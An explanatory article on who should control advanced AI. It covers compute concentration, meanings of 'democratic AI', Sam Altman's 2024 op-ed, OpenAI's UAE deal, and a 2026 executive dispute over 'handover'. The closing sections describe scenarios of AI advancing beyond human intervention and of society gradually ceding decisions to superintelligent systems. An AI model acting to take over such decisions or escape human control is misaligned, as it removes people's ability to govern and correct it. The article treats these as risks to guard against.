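# Who should control advanced AI: democratic and authoritarian visions, and the dispute over concentrated or distributed power

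## What does it mean to control advanced AI?

AI companies, governments and researchers disagree about who should control advanced artificial intelligence, including who should build the most capable systems, who may use them, who should profit, and who should make the rules. The dispute is partly international, with the United States and China as the main rivals, and partly domestic, over the power of a few companies over the public and sometimes over the state. In July 2024 Sam Altman, the head of the American company OpenAI, argued that either a US-led coalition of democracies or authoritarian governments would lead the technology, with no third option.

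The stakes look high to those involved because the leading companies say they mean to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreement that any such system exists.

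### Frontier models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Because this boundary moves as the technology improves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a China-led survey from the World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by what a system can do rather than by a fixed threshold for its size or the computing used to build it.

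These models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. In training, the network processes enormous amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly when the output is wrong. The resulting abilities are stored in the weights, not programmed by hand. The weights are a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has that file and enough computers can run the model.

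With a closed model, the company keeps the model's weights on servers it controls, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. The company can refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and modify it. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so recipients don't have what they need to reproduce the model. A company can release a closed model's weights at any time, but it cannot recall the copies afterward. Anyone with a copy can also train the safeguards out of it, a problem that *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) raises in discussing cyberattacks.

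Compute means the chips, software and data centres needed to train and run a model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even with government funding, a South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom used a small fraction of that hardware to train a large model called A.X K1. Training took about 73 days on between 1,024 and 1,536 chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

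Models need compute even after training, because every answer they give uses some. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half to serve its roughly one billion users. OpenAI's computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes.

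Better methods do little to make up for a lack of compute at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress there mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while the improvements that all developers share made training only about 7.5 times more efficient. Technique matters more below the frontier. Some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, and abilities that were once expensive later appear in smaller, cheaper models. One way this happens is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because it requires a stronger model to copy from, distillation helps followers catch up but not take the lead.

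Costs on this scale favour firms that can finance big projects themselves or reserve chips years ahead. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a cycle in which compute produces better models, these models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more data centres. University groups can study smaller models but often cannot reproduce or check the companies' claims about the largest ones.

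### The main actors

Five American developers are at or near the front of AI development. OpenAI makes the GPT models and the chatbot ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models. Like OpenAI, it rents nearly all its hardware from cloud companies. Google DeepMind, which is part of Google, makes the Gemini models. Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Meta, the owner of Facebook, published the Llama family of open-weight models, the most common base for government-backed models in other countries. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models.

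The leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and Zhipu, and several of them release open-weight models. The US government has legal authority over the American companies, and it tries to hold back Chinese competitors with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines abroad. The Chinese government regulates the AI services its companies offer at home and promotes its own plans for international rules.

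How many of these actors lead depends on the measure. In a ranking of 4 September 2026 by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the first two places, and Meta was the third-ranked lab. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

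The frontier AI industry looks fragmented when measured by developer but close to a duopoly when measured by country. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains, uses an index of market concentration on which 10,000 would mean a single supplier. The index was about 490 for developers in 2025. For countries, it rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, though the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released through July. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models in the sample and American organisations released 68. These counts weight all models equally, regardless of capability, so the low figure for developers is weak evidence of how many firms can compete for first place.

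Hardware is concentrated too. CNAS estimates, from a 2025 count of chip clusters, that 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI is in the United States and China. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Much of it serves purposes other than frontier AI, and Epoch AI cautions that the top labs probably do not use most of the total, although their share may grow. Almost every state other than the United States and China uses frontier models through interfaces and cloud services that it does not own.

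### Building, using, profiting and making the rules

Building a model is only one part of controlling it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is relative, so one has to ask who is in control and at what level. By this definition, Meta lost control of how LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, was used. It released the model in early 2023 and meant to give the weights only to researchers and others it approved case by case. About a week later someone leaked them, and they have been public ever since.

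Many AI companies have promised to "democratise" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four different meanings of this promise, each corresponding to something an actor can control.

- Use: making it easier for many people to use AI, through lower prices, simpler interfaces or better internet access.
- Development: helping more people design and modify AI. More than 1,000 volunteers around the world, for example, built the language model BLOOM, which works in 46 languages.
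- Profits: spreading the money that AI brings in, whether by taxation, by philanthropy or by a "windfall clause", under which a firm binds itself to give away part of any profits that exceed, say, one percent of world economic output.
- Governance: spreading influence over the decisions about whether, how and by whom AI is to be built, used and shared.

A model can be open in one of these respects and closed in another. Stability AI let anyone who accepted its terms download, modify and build on its image generator, Stable Diffusion. This opened up use and development, but governance remained closed because the company alone decided on the release. Emad Mostaque, its chief executive at the time, defended the decision by objecting to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger and colleagues observe that he was explaining why his company spread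 the technology and did not address who should make such a choice.

The four aims can also conflict. A drug-discovery tool would directly benefit a fairly small group of researchers, but others could use it to find new toxins for chemical weapons. If the public prefers to restrict such a tool, democratic governance requires less access. A company could use tiered access, releasing a model's most dangerous abilities only to approved users. The resulting medicines could still reach everyone who needs them.

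Seger and colleagues rank governance above wider use, development and profit-sharing. They argue that these three are good only insofar as the people affected would accept them, and that democratic procedures are the way to find out whether they would. They compare the case with legal limits on certain medicines.

Mostaque's objection still has some force against this. Distributing copies of a model limits concentration of power, where one actor or a few can dominate the rest without effective checks, and it does so even in countries where nobody can vote on the matter. But whoever publishes the weights makes a permanent decision for everyone else. The ranking seems right about what would justify a decision. It is harder to apply, because the effects of a frontier model cross borders and, as Seger and colleagues concede, existing democratic institutions reach only the decisions made inside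 democratic societies.

### Three senses of "democratic"

The word "democratic" is also ambiguous. A model can be called democratic because a company in a democracy built it, because many people can use it, or because a democratic process decided what its makers and users may do. When Altman used the phrase "democratic AI" in 2024, he combined the first two senses, referring to AI that the United States and its allies lead and spread widely.

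AI researchers who discuss democratisation mostly have access in mind. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75 percent of the papers it examined that discussed democratisation gave no goal for it, and that the goals in the rest were chiefly wider access and use. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, objects that such access is a lease, which lets customers use the system while the owner keeps control. The objection is strongest for closed models. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model no longer depends on the owner's permission to run it, though Rehak argues that such users still lack what they would need to make their own large model.

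Each of the three senses can hold without the others. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an American company, let partners in Project Glasswing use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before any public release. During that period the model was democratic only in origin, because few people could use it and the company had chosen them. DeepSeek's open-weight models are democratic only in access. People in any country can download them, but they come from a one-party state and no electorate had a say in their release. An example of democratic decision alone has to be hypothetical, such as a parliament voting to let only licensed laboratories use a powerful Chinese model. The model would have no democratic origin and few users, but the voters' elected representatives would have decided who could use it.

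Few decisions about frontier AI have been made democratically. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, cite two experiments in public consultation, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as initial steps. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, accept that such efforts have brought improvements but distinguish democratic input from democratic control, because a company that invites input still sets the agenda and chooses where input is welcome. They most want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, a choice that a few people at a few companies were making when they wrote the essay. They also fear that even if AI systems worked as intended, voters and officials might delegate one task of government after another to systems that perform it better, until AI systems were setting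 society's priorities. Handover is the usual term for major decisions about society passing from people to AI systems.

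## What did Sam Altman argue in 2024?

In his 2024 op-ed for the Washington Post, Altman worried mainly that authoritarian governments would take the lead in AI. When he and his co-founders started OpenAI in 2015, they feared instead that one AI system would dominate everything else, and they wanted to prevent this by spreading the technology widely.

### From spreading AI to keeping a lead

OpenAI began as a non-profit research company with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and promised to encourage its researchers to publish their work. The statement seems to have originally included the word "safely", which is missing from the version now on OpenAI's site. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day after the statement, quotes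 the company's website as calling for AI to be spread as broadly "as is possible safely".

Altman argued for distributing AI widely as a defence against bad actors. He reasoned that most humans are good and together restrain the few who are not. In an interview quoted in the electronics magazine Elektor, he said "many, many AIs" would stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought this far more likely to work than a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else.

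The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open?* objected to the plan almost at once. It imagines elites who make sure no country can monopolise atomic weapons by sending every household in the world instructions for building one. Within a week, both hemispheres are in ruins. Altman's reasoning works if people with ordinary AI can stop an attacker who also has ordinary AI, but if attack is much easier than defence, every extra copy adds to the danger.

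The founders soon changed what they promised to spread. On an early mission page, which probably dates from the second half of 2017 because it mentions a staff of 60, OpenAI promised to build safe AGI and distribute its benefits as widely as possible, which a company can do without giving anyone else the technology.

Money was part of the reason. Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had first planned to raise $100 million, but OpenAI later recounted that by early 2017 they had concluded AGI would take vast amounts of compute. In December 2024, during a lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published many of the founders' emails from this period. It chose them to support its own side, though some are unflattering to people on that side. In July 2017 the research director, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware and advised the company to "lock down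 an overwhelming hardware advantage", which is hard to reconcile with distributing AI as evenly as possible.

Nine days later, Musk forwarded a news article about the Chinese government's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He predicted that China would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work, and suggested this might be "another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and listed three stages for the organisation: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and later a "government project", with question marks for the date.

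In the same emails, Brockman and Sutskever warned about power inside the company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On 20 September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever replied that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one, and concluded that nobody should build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also could not see why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and they asked how AGI connected to his political goals.

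The possible dictators in this exchange were businessmen at companies in democratic countries. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to judge a structure by what it would allow, regardless of what its leader intended at the time. Both points are relevant to what Altman wrote seven years later.

Altman's 2023 proposals were international. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Brockman and Sutskever, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities around the world. Any project above a set level of capability or compute would answer to an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. To coordinate the leading developers, major governments could set up a joint project that existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year. The three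 named neither the United States nor China. They wrote that people around the world should "democratically decide" the limits on AI systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to arrange this.

### The op-ed's premises

The Washington Post published Altman's op-ed, "Who will control the future of AI?", on 25 July 2024. The day before, he told Axios (2024) that he was grateful for some of what the White House and Congress were doing but didn't see "the level of seriousness that this warrants". Ma's report for Fortune, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (2024), quotes the op-ed's central passages. Its argument has roughly the following premises and conclusion.

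1. AI is about to bring a decisive period in human history, so the question of who controls it is urgent.
2. Two futures are possible. In one, the United States and its allies advance a global AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the other, AI falls to "nations or movements that don't share our values", which entrench themselves with it and extend their reach. There is "no third option".
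3. The authoritarian future would be much worse. Such governments would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits to themselves, force companies to hand over user data, and develop new means of spying and cyberattack.
4. The United States leads, because its political system has left companies, entrepreneurs and academics free to innovate, but it could lose that lead to governments willing to spend enormous sums.
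5. Those who have a lead have a responsibility to make the choice now.

Conclusion: the United States should form a coalition of like-minded countries and adopt a strategy that keeps the coalition ahead.

As evidence for the fourth premise, Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world and China's aim of leading by 2030. China does have this aim, which CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, traces to a 2017 State Council plan that it describes as aspirational. It is less clear what China means by leading. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) calls the idea of a two-country race to AGI misleading. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) adds that China's main blueprint for AI concentrates on applying AI across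 industries and never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

This weakens Altman's case for urgency more than his premise. His op-ed did not claim that China was racing to AGI, and a government could also gain a great deal of power by being first to use ordinary AI across its economy and police. Transformer also notes that the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI. But several countries can do well in a race to adopt a technology. The case for hurrying is much stronger if the race is to a single decisive invention, because being second may then be worth very little.

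The fifth premise has a gap, because a country that leads may well have a duty to choose carefully, but it could choose to use its lead to slow down or to bargain. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that it "doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and he recommended "better red than dead", the Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war. A defender of the op-ed could reply that only a country that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, and that a lead would strengthen its bargaining position.

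### The four demands

Altman's programme had four parts, the first of which was security. He argued that companies and the government should together develop better defences for data centres to stop hackers from stealing model weights or training data, since a lead is worth little if a rival can copy the model.

The second was infrastructure, which he called "destiny". He said early investment in fibre-optic cable and other broadband lines had kept America at the centre of the digital revolution for decades, and he wanted public-private partnerships to build far more data centres and power plants. He also asked for investment in training researchers and engineers.

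The third, "commercial diplomacy", covered the terms on which other countries could join. Altman wanted Washington to make clear how it would apply export controls and foreign investment rules, and which chips, training data and code companies could place in data centres abroad. He thought some code might be too sensitive to leave the United States, but he wanted open-source models to be readily available to developers in coalition countries, because the country that exports the technology also exports the values built into it. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* notes that these values may not be the ones he had in mind, since studies had found a left-leaning bias in ChatGPT.

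The fourth was a search for new institutions to set norms, with a particular focus on safety and a role for poorer countries. The IAEA, which had been the centre of the 2023 proposal, was now "just one potential model". He sketched two more:

- A network could connect the AI safety institutes that countries such as Japan and Britain were setting up. An investment fund would help countries expand their own computing capacity if they committed themselves to "democratic AI protocols".
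- A body could follow the example of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's system of names and addresses. The US government set it up in 1998, and it later became an independent non-profit with representatives from around the world.

The fund is the more interesting idea, because it would give countries a reason to accept the rules. Its effect would depend on what the protocols require and who writes them, and Altman left both open. ICANN was an American creation that passed out of American control, but its job was comparatively easy because everyone who uses the internet gains from a common system of addresses. A rule that holds back a frontier developer puts that developer at a disadvantage, and others gain by breaking it. Neither of the new models, as Altman described them, would have the power to inspect a system or restrict its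 use, as the agency proposed in 2023 would have had.

### Is there no third option?

Altman's claim that there are only two possible futures is false if taken literally. Each of his futures specifies both who leads and what the leader does, but the first doesn't determine the second. An American company could lead and keep its best model to itself, and a Chinese company can publish weights that anyone may download, as DeepSeek does. There might also be no single leader. Fourteen months earlier, Altman had put his name to two further possibilities, the joint government project and the agreed limit on growth.

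He also wrote in the op-ed that setting global norms would require the United States to "engage with China" and keep up a dialogue. This need not contradict the rest of his argument, since rivals can negotiate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed arms agreements while each tried to stay ahead. On this reading, the two options concern who holds the lead, and the dialogue concerns a few dangers that both sides want to avoid. But if China has a real part in writing the rules, control over them is shared, which is a third option for at least that part of the problem.

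Altman's claim that there is "no third option" is easier to defend as a prediction that neutral arrangements will collapse into one of the two futures than as a literal statement. Joint projects and growth limits need enforcement, and if a powerful authoritarian state refuses to join, or joins and cheats, the outcome again depends on who is ahead. The 2023 essay supports this to some degree, since it argues that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, which might still fail. The prediction might be right, but Altman gave no evidence for it.

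Altman's prediction could also be self-fulfilling. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued a month after the op-ed that an us-versus-them framing wins government support but gives China a reason to join a risky arms race. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained that the new US plan for AI, which opens by announcing a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. One remark about a later document is weak evidence, but such an effect is still plausible because Altman asked China to discuss common rules with a coalition whose declared purpose was to stay ahead of it.

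### Is AI from a democracy democratic?

Altman judged whether AI was democratic by where it came from and how widely it was available. None of his four demands would give voters a say in what AI companies build or release, although in 2023 he had wanted people around the world to decide the limits on AI.

A company based in a democracy isn't necessarily under public control. In *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?*, AI researcher Oren Etzioni sets out the case that AI harms self-government. He includes the argument from Marietje Schaake's book *The Tech Coup* that unelected companies now perform functions that once belonged to governments.

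A defender would answer that American companies work under laws that voters can change, and that courts, journalists and rivals can expose them. The public can read the "AGI dictatorship" emails, for example, because one founder was able to sue OpenAI and the company wanted to answer him. A citizen of a one-party state has little chance of learning what the founders of its leading laboratory wrote to each other about power. This advantage makes democratic control possible, but legislators still have to exercise that control, and Altman did not ask them to pass any law that would bind his company.

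Altman's argument also depends on the United States remaining the kind of democracy he describes. If its elections or courts weakened, his programme would leave a less accountable government with the largest data centres, the best-guarded models and the power to decide which other countries got chips. His phrase "nations or movements" is broad enough to include an authoritarian movement inside a democracy, but all four of his demands concern the country's position relative to others.

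Defenders can fairly say that a democracy that might decay is less risky than a state that is already authoritarian, and that a group of allies is safer than one country because the others could object. This is a convincing reason to prefer the coalition as leader, but it does not show that the leader needs no checks. Brockman and Sutskever's objection to Musk, that a structure is bad if it is safe only while the people at the top behave well, applies to countries too. The allies could provide a check if they held their own chips and model weights, but under Altman's plan they would get open-source models and perhaps help with computing capacity, while Washington decided what had to stay in the United States.

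### Reception

Some readers accepted the op-ed's central claim. In *The Future of AI*, the lawyer and blogger Losey (2024) agreed with Altman that the world stood at a crossroads, and recommended the op-ed to his readers at the end of that year. Most published criticism concerned Altman's motives and omissions more than the danger from authoritarian states. The Decoder called his worries about authoritarian control reasonable but said his programme resembled a wish list for raising his company's profits.

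In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, says that Altman wants to "position the AI sector as a national champion". Bade says every emerging technology sector presents itself as essential to American power and concludes that the government should subsidise it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, complains in the same article that Altman did not mention how AI's enormous demand for electricity affects the climate. She also complains that he worried about hackers stealing training data from companies like OpenAI, but not about those companies "stealing training data from the people who created it".

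GZERO Media also thought the timing was political. Kamala Harris had just entered the presidential race and made it a toss-up, so Altman could no longer count on a hands-off Republican administration. This is a guess about his motives, and he had been making versions of the argument for some time.

The sharpest reply, the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, came out the same day as the op-ed. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Washington advocacy group, agreed with Altman on cybersecurity and export controls but called the safety part "vaporware", the industry's term for a product that is announced but never delivered. He complained that Altman asked for no immediate regulation, only for investments that would help Altman's own business and for an international body that might exist in the distant future. Green-Lowe wanted Congress to act and Americans to have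 a voice in how AI affects their lives.

OpenAI had also lost some goodwill by that summer. Ma recalls that it had recently put Paul Nakasone, a retired general, on its board's safety committee, and that the whistleblower Edward Snowden responded by warning people never to trust the company. In May, the actress Scarlett Johansson had protested that one of OpenAI's voices sounded like hers after she had declined to lend her own. OpenAI denied that the voice was hers but withdrew it.

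A company can profit from a policy that is also right, so self-interest alone does not refute Altman's argument. Parts of the programme did not obviously help OpenAI, since freely available models compete with the closed ones it sells. The 2017 emails show two founders worrying about China in private, with no official to persuade, but the worry also served as a reason to become a for-profit company. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told US intelligence officials that same year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

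Green-Lowe's complaint holds up whatever Altman's motives were. Altman made concrete, immediate requests that would bring money and protection to American AI companies, but only listed possible institutions that might one day restrain them. A reader who accepts all his premises about authoritarian governments can still ask why those institutions had to come later.

Altman was still using this framing in July 2026, when The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* called the choice between two futures the "spine" of his position. By August, however, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described him as trying to take both sides in a newer dispute over whether to spread the most powerful models or contain them.

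## How has Altman's position changed since 2024?

Altman still describes the future of AI as a choice between a good outcome and a bad one, but he has changed his account of who would cause the bad one. Through 2025, he and OpenAI named authoritarian states, above all China. In April 2026 he named a small number of companies, and by November he was warning that people could lose control of the future to AI itself. He added each new warning without withdrawing the earlier ones.

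### OpenAI for Countries

For about a year after the op-ed, OpenAI kept using its language. In May 2025, while announcing that its non-profit would keep control of the business, OpenAI wrote that it wanted "to make sure democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI". A month later, OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a paper about Europe, identified the rival as China and its "autocratic version of AI".

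On 7 May 2025 OpenAI (2025) turned the idea into a commercial programme, OpenAI for Countries. The company offers to help a government build data centres on its territory, to supply a customised ChatGPT to its citizens, and to set up a fund for local start-ups. In return, the partner country invests in Stargate, the American data-centre project that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI works with the US government on these deals and wanted ten countries or regions in the first phase. One of its guiding principles, according to its document on the programme's security, is a broad international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". Altman had asked Washington to assemble such a coalition in 2024, but by May 2025 his company was recruiting members itself.

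The launch announcement also defined "democratic AI" more fully than the op-ed had. OpenAI applied the term to AI that protects long-standing democratic principles, such as people deciding how to use and direct AI, governments not using it to tighten their control, and companies competing freely. OpenAI mentioned public input into AI only as something it hoped to explore. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that people in the United States and elsewhere disagreed about what the term means, and that much would depend on how far OpenAI was willing to customise ChatGPT.

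### Selling "democratic AI" to a monarchy

Later that month OpenAI announced its first partner, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of hereditary monarchies. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the company and its partners planned a one-gigawatt cluster of chips in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE would invest in Stargate sites in the United States. The UAE would also become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide. OpenAI hoped this and later deals would lay the foundation for a "democratically powered AI network".

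The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026, but in late October it was unclear how far the work had progressed, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Iranian strikes had damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March, and Iran's military had named Stargate as a target in a video in April. Stargate is the first phase of a larger campus, which the UAE was redesigning as a network of smaller sites with underground facilities and air defences. In the op-ed, Altman had worried about hackers stealing from data centres, but data centres abroad also need protection from missiles.

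Many governments want their own AI infrastructure, and OpenAI's case for the deal depends on the risk that they will turn to China if they cannot get it from American companies. A country that builds with OpenAI uses American technology, helps to pay for American data centres, and gives its people access to a leading chatbot. The deal serves the aim of the 2024 argument well if that aim was to keep the United States ahead.

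The UAE deal fits the rest of Altman's argument badly. He had feared that authoritarian governments would use AI to entrench their power, and OpenAI's definition of democratic AI includes preventing this. He had also wanted countries to accept "democratic AI protocols" in exchange for help with computing capacity. OpenAI's announcement of the deal includes no promise by the Emirati government about surveillance or free speech.

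*The Myth of “Democratic AI”*, a critical 2025 article in The Preamble, reports that the UAE already uses facial recognition databases and tools that monitor critics and activists. It quotes Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who says "you can't conflate governments and humans". Her point is that human rights belong to people. Supplying AI to a government that does not protect its citizens' free expression may help it control them.

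Customised models make this objection more concrete. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported on 6 February 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, on a ChatGPT for the UAE's government that would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI would adjust the model's behaviour with further training rather than retrain the underlying model, which would cost too much. The public would still get the global version of ChatGPT, with notices wherever Emirati law blocks an answer.

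OpenAI published its rules for such adaptations on the same day, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The company says it will not let anyone use its models, in any deployment, for mass surveillance, persecution, large-scale manipulation or eroding participation in civic life. It makes three further promises for products it provides directly to consumers. Users will have easy access to reliable information that is critical to their safety. Localisation may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. The chatbot will tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons.

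These are real protections for an ordinary ChatGPT user in Dubai. But a version the government runs for its own staff might not count as a consumer product, and then only the red lines would clearly apply. A chatbot that gives civil servants the monarchy's view of a political question may not cross any of them. OpenAI would also have to enforce the rules against a powerful business partner. Albergotti notes that G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, and that MGX, an investment vehicle backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

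The case for including the UAE in the coalition is therefore that it is useful to the United States. That is a normal reason for an alliance, and democracies have often had undemocratic allies. But "democratic AI" then describes who supplies the technology, while the op-ed's moral argument was about what governments would do with it.

### From rival states to a few companies

On 26 April 2026, Altman (2026) described a different pair of futures in *Our principles*. Either "a small handful of companies" would use and control superintelligence, or people would hold power in a decentralised way. The essay names no rival country. The first of its five principles, democratisation, commits OpenAI to resisting the consolidation of power by giving everyone access to AI and by ensuring that democratic processes, not AI laboratories alone, settle the key decisions.

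The second of these commitments includes public decision-making, the sense of "democratic" that the op-ed had left out. Altman did not say which decisions he meant or what would happen if voters chose something that OpenAI opposed.

Altman still warned about the older threat of authoritarian control. Around June, OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* listed governments alongside companies and individuals as possible holders of too much power. In an interview on 25 July, Altman again framed the choice as AI authoritarianism or liberty. On 23 August, he told the podcast host David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* reports a belief that he was referring to Dario Amodei of Anthropic,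 who has his own plan for a coalition of democracies.

Altman brought the different threats together in his address to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The most detailed account is *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Altman described two ways AI could go badly wrong: it could advance so fast that people can no longer follow it or intervene, or power could become concentrated. On the first, he said that nobody should train a model without a very strong case that people could control it, and that a risk of catastrophe was unacceptable whether it was 10 percent or 0.1 percent.

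On that second danger, Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "no one person or company or country" should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Taken at face value, this applies to the United States as well as China. In 2024, he had favored sharing American models with allies partly because a country that exports technology also exports its values. The two positions are compatible if other countries are free to refuse or adapt the models, but Altman no longer treated American leadership as a sufficient safeguard.

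He asked for national and international standards for measuring what models can do and checking whether their safeguards are adequate. He wanted the standards to suit developers of both open and closed models, with each government deciding how to write them into law. The US government was unlikely to lead such an effort. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios opposed a global regulator at the same meeting.

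### The dispute over handover

In November Altman addressed the possibility that people might give up control without any human dictator taking it. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reported on 4 November that he had written on X that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement should constrain progress in AI. Two weeks later he said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, strongly disagreed with handing over control gradually. He said companies had to guard against both deliberate and accidental transfers of control and take competitive pressure into account.

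Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made the same objection. After Anthropic's success with a famous mathematical problem, he wrote on X that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". On 25 November Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that executives at leading AI companies were pushing back against the view, common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea was extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, but that not all of them think it is good.

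Amodei replied on X the same day, in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but argued that even if it were true, nobody should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

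The evidence that Amodei himself favours a handover is weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined the dispute in his newsletter, thezvi, and found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample he found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, and he doubted that the slide had received full corporate approval. He also thought Axios's phrase "top AI executives" was largely code for a line that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, often puts out. None of this shows what Anthropic's employees believe, and Amodei's post does not address that.

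### Automating a task and giving up authority

Much of the argument confused AI doing work with AI governing people, which Amodei separated in his reply. AI can drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole program without governing anyone. He thought this kind of automation could save many lives, but that society might need to slow it where jobs would disappear too quickly. Anthropic also did not expect it to be safe for its Claude models to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. Amodei added that no single decision-maker should settle such questions, and that governments, companies and individual consumers would each settle some of them.

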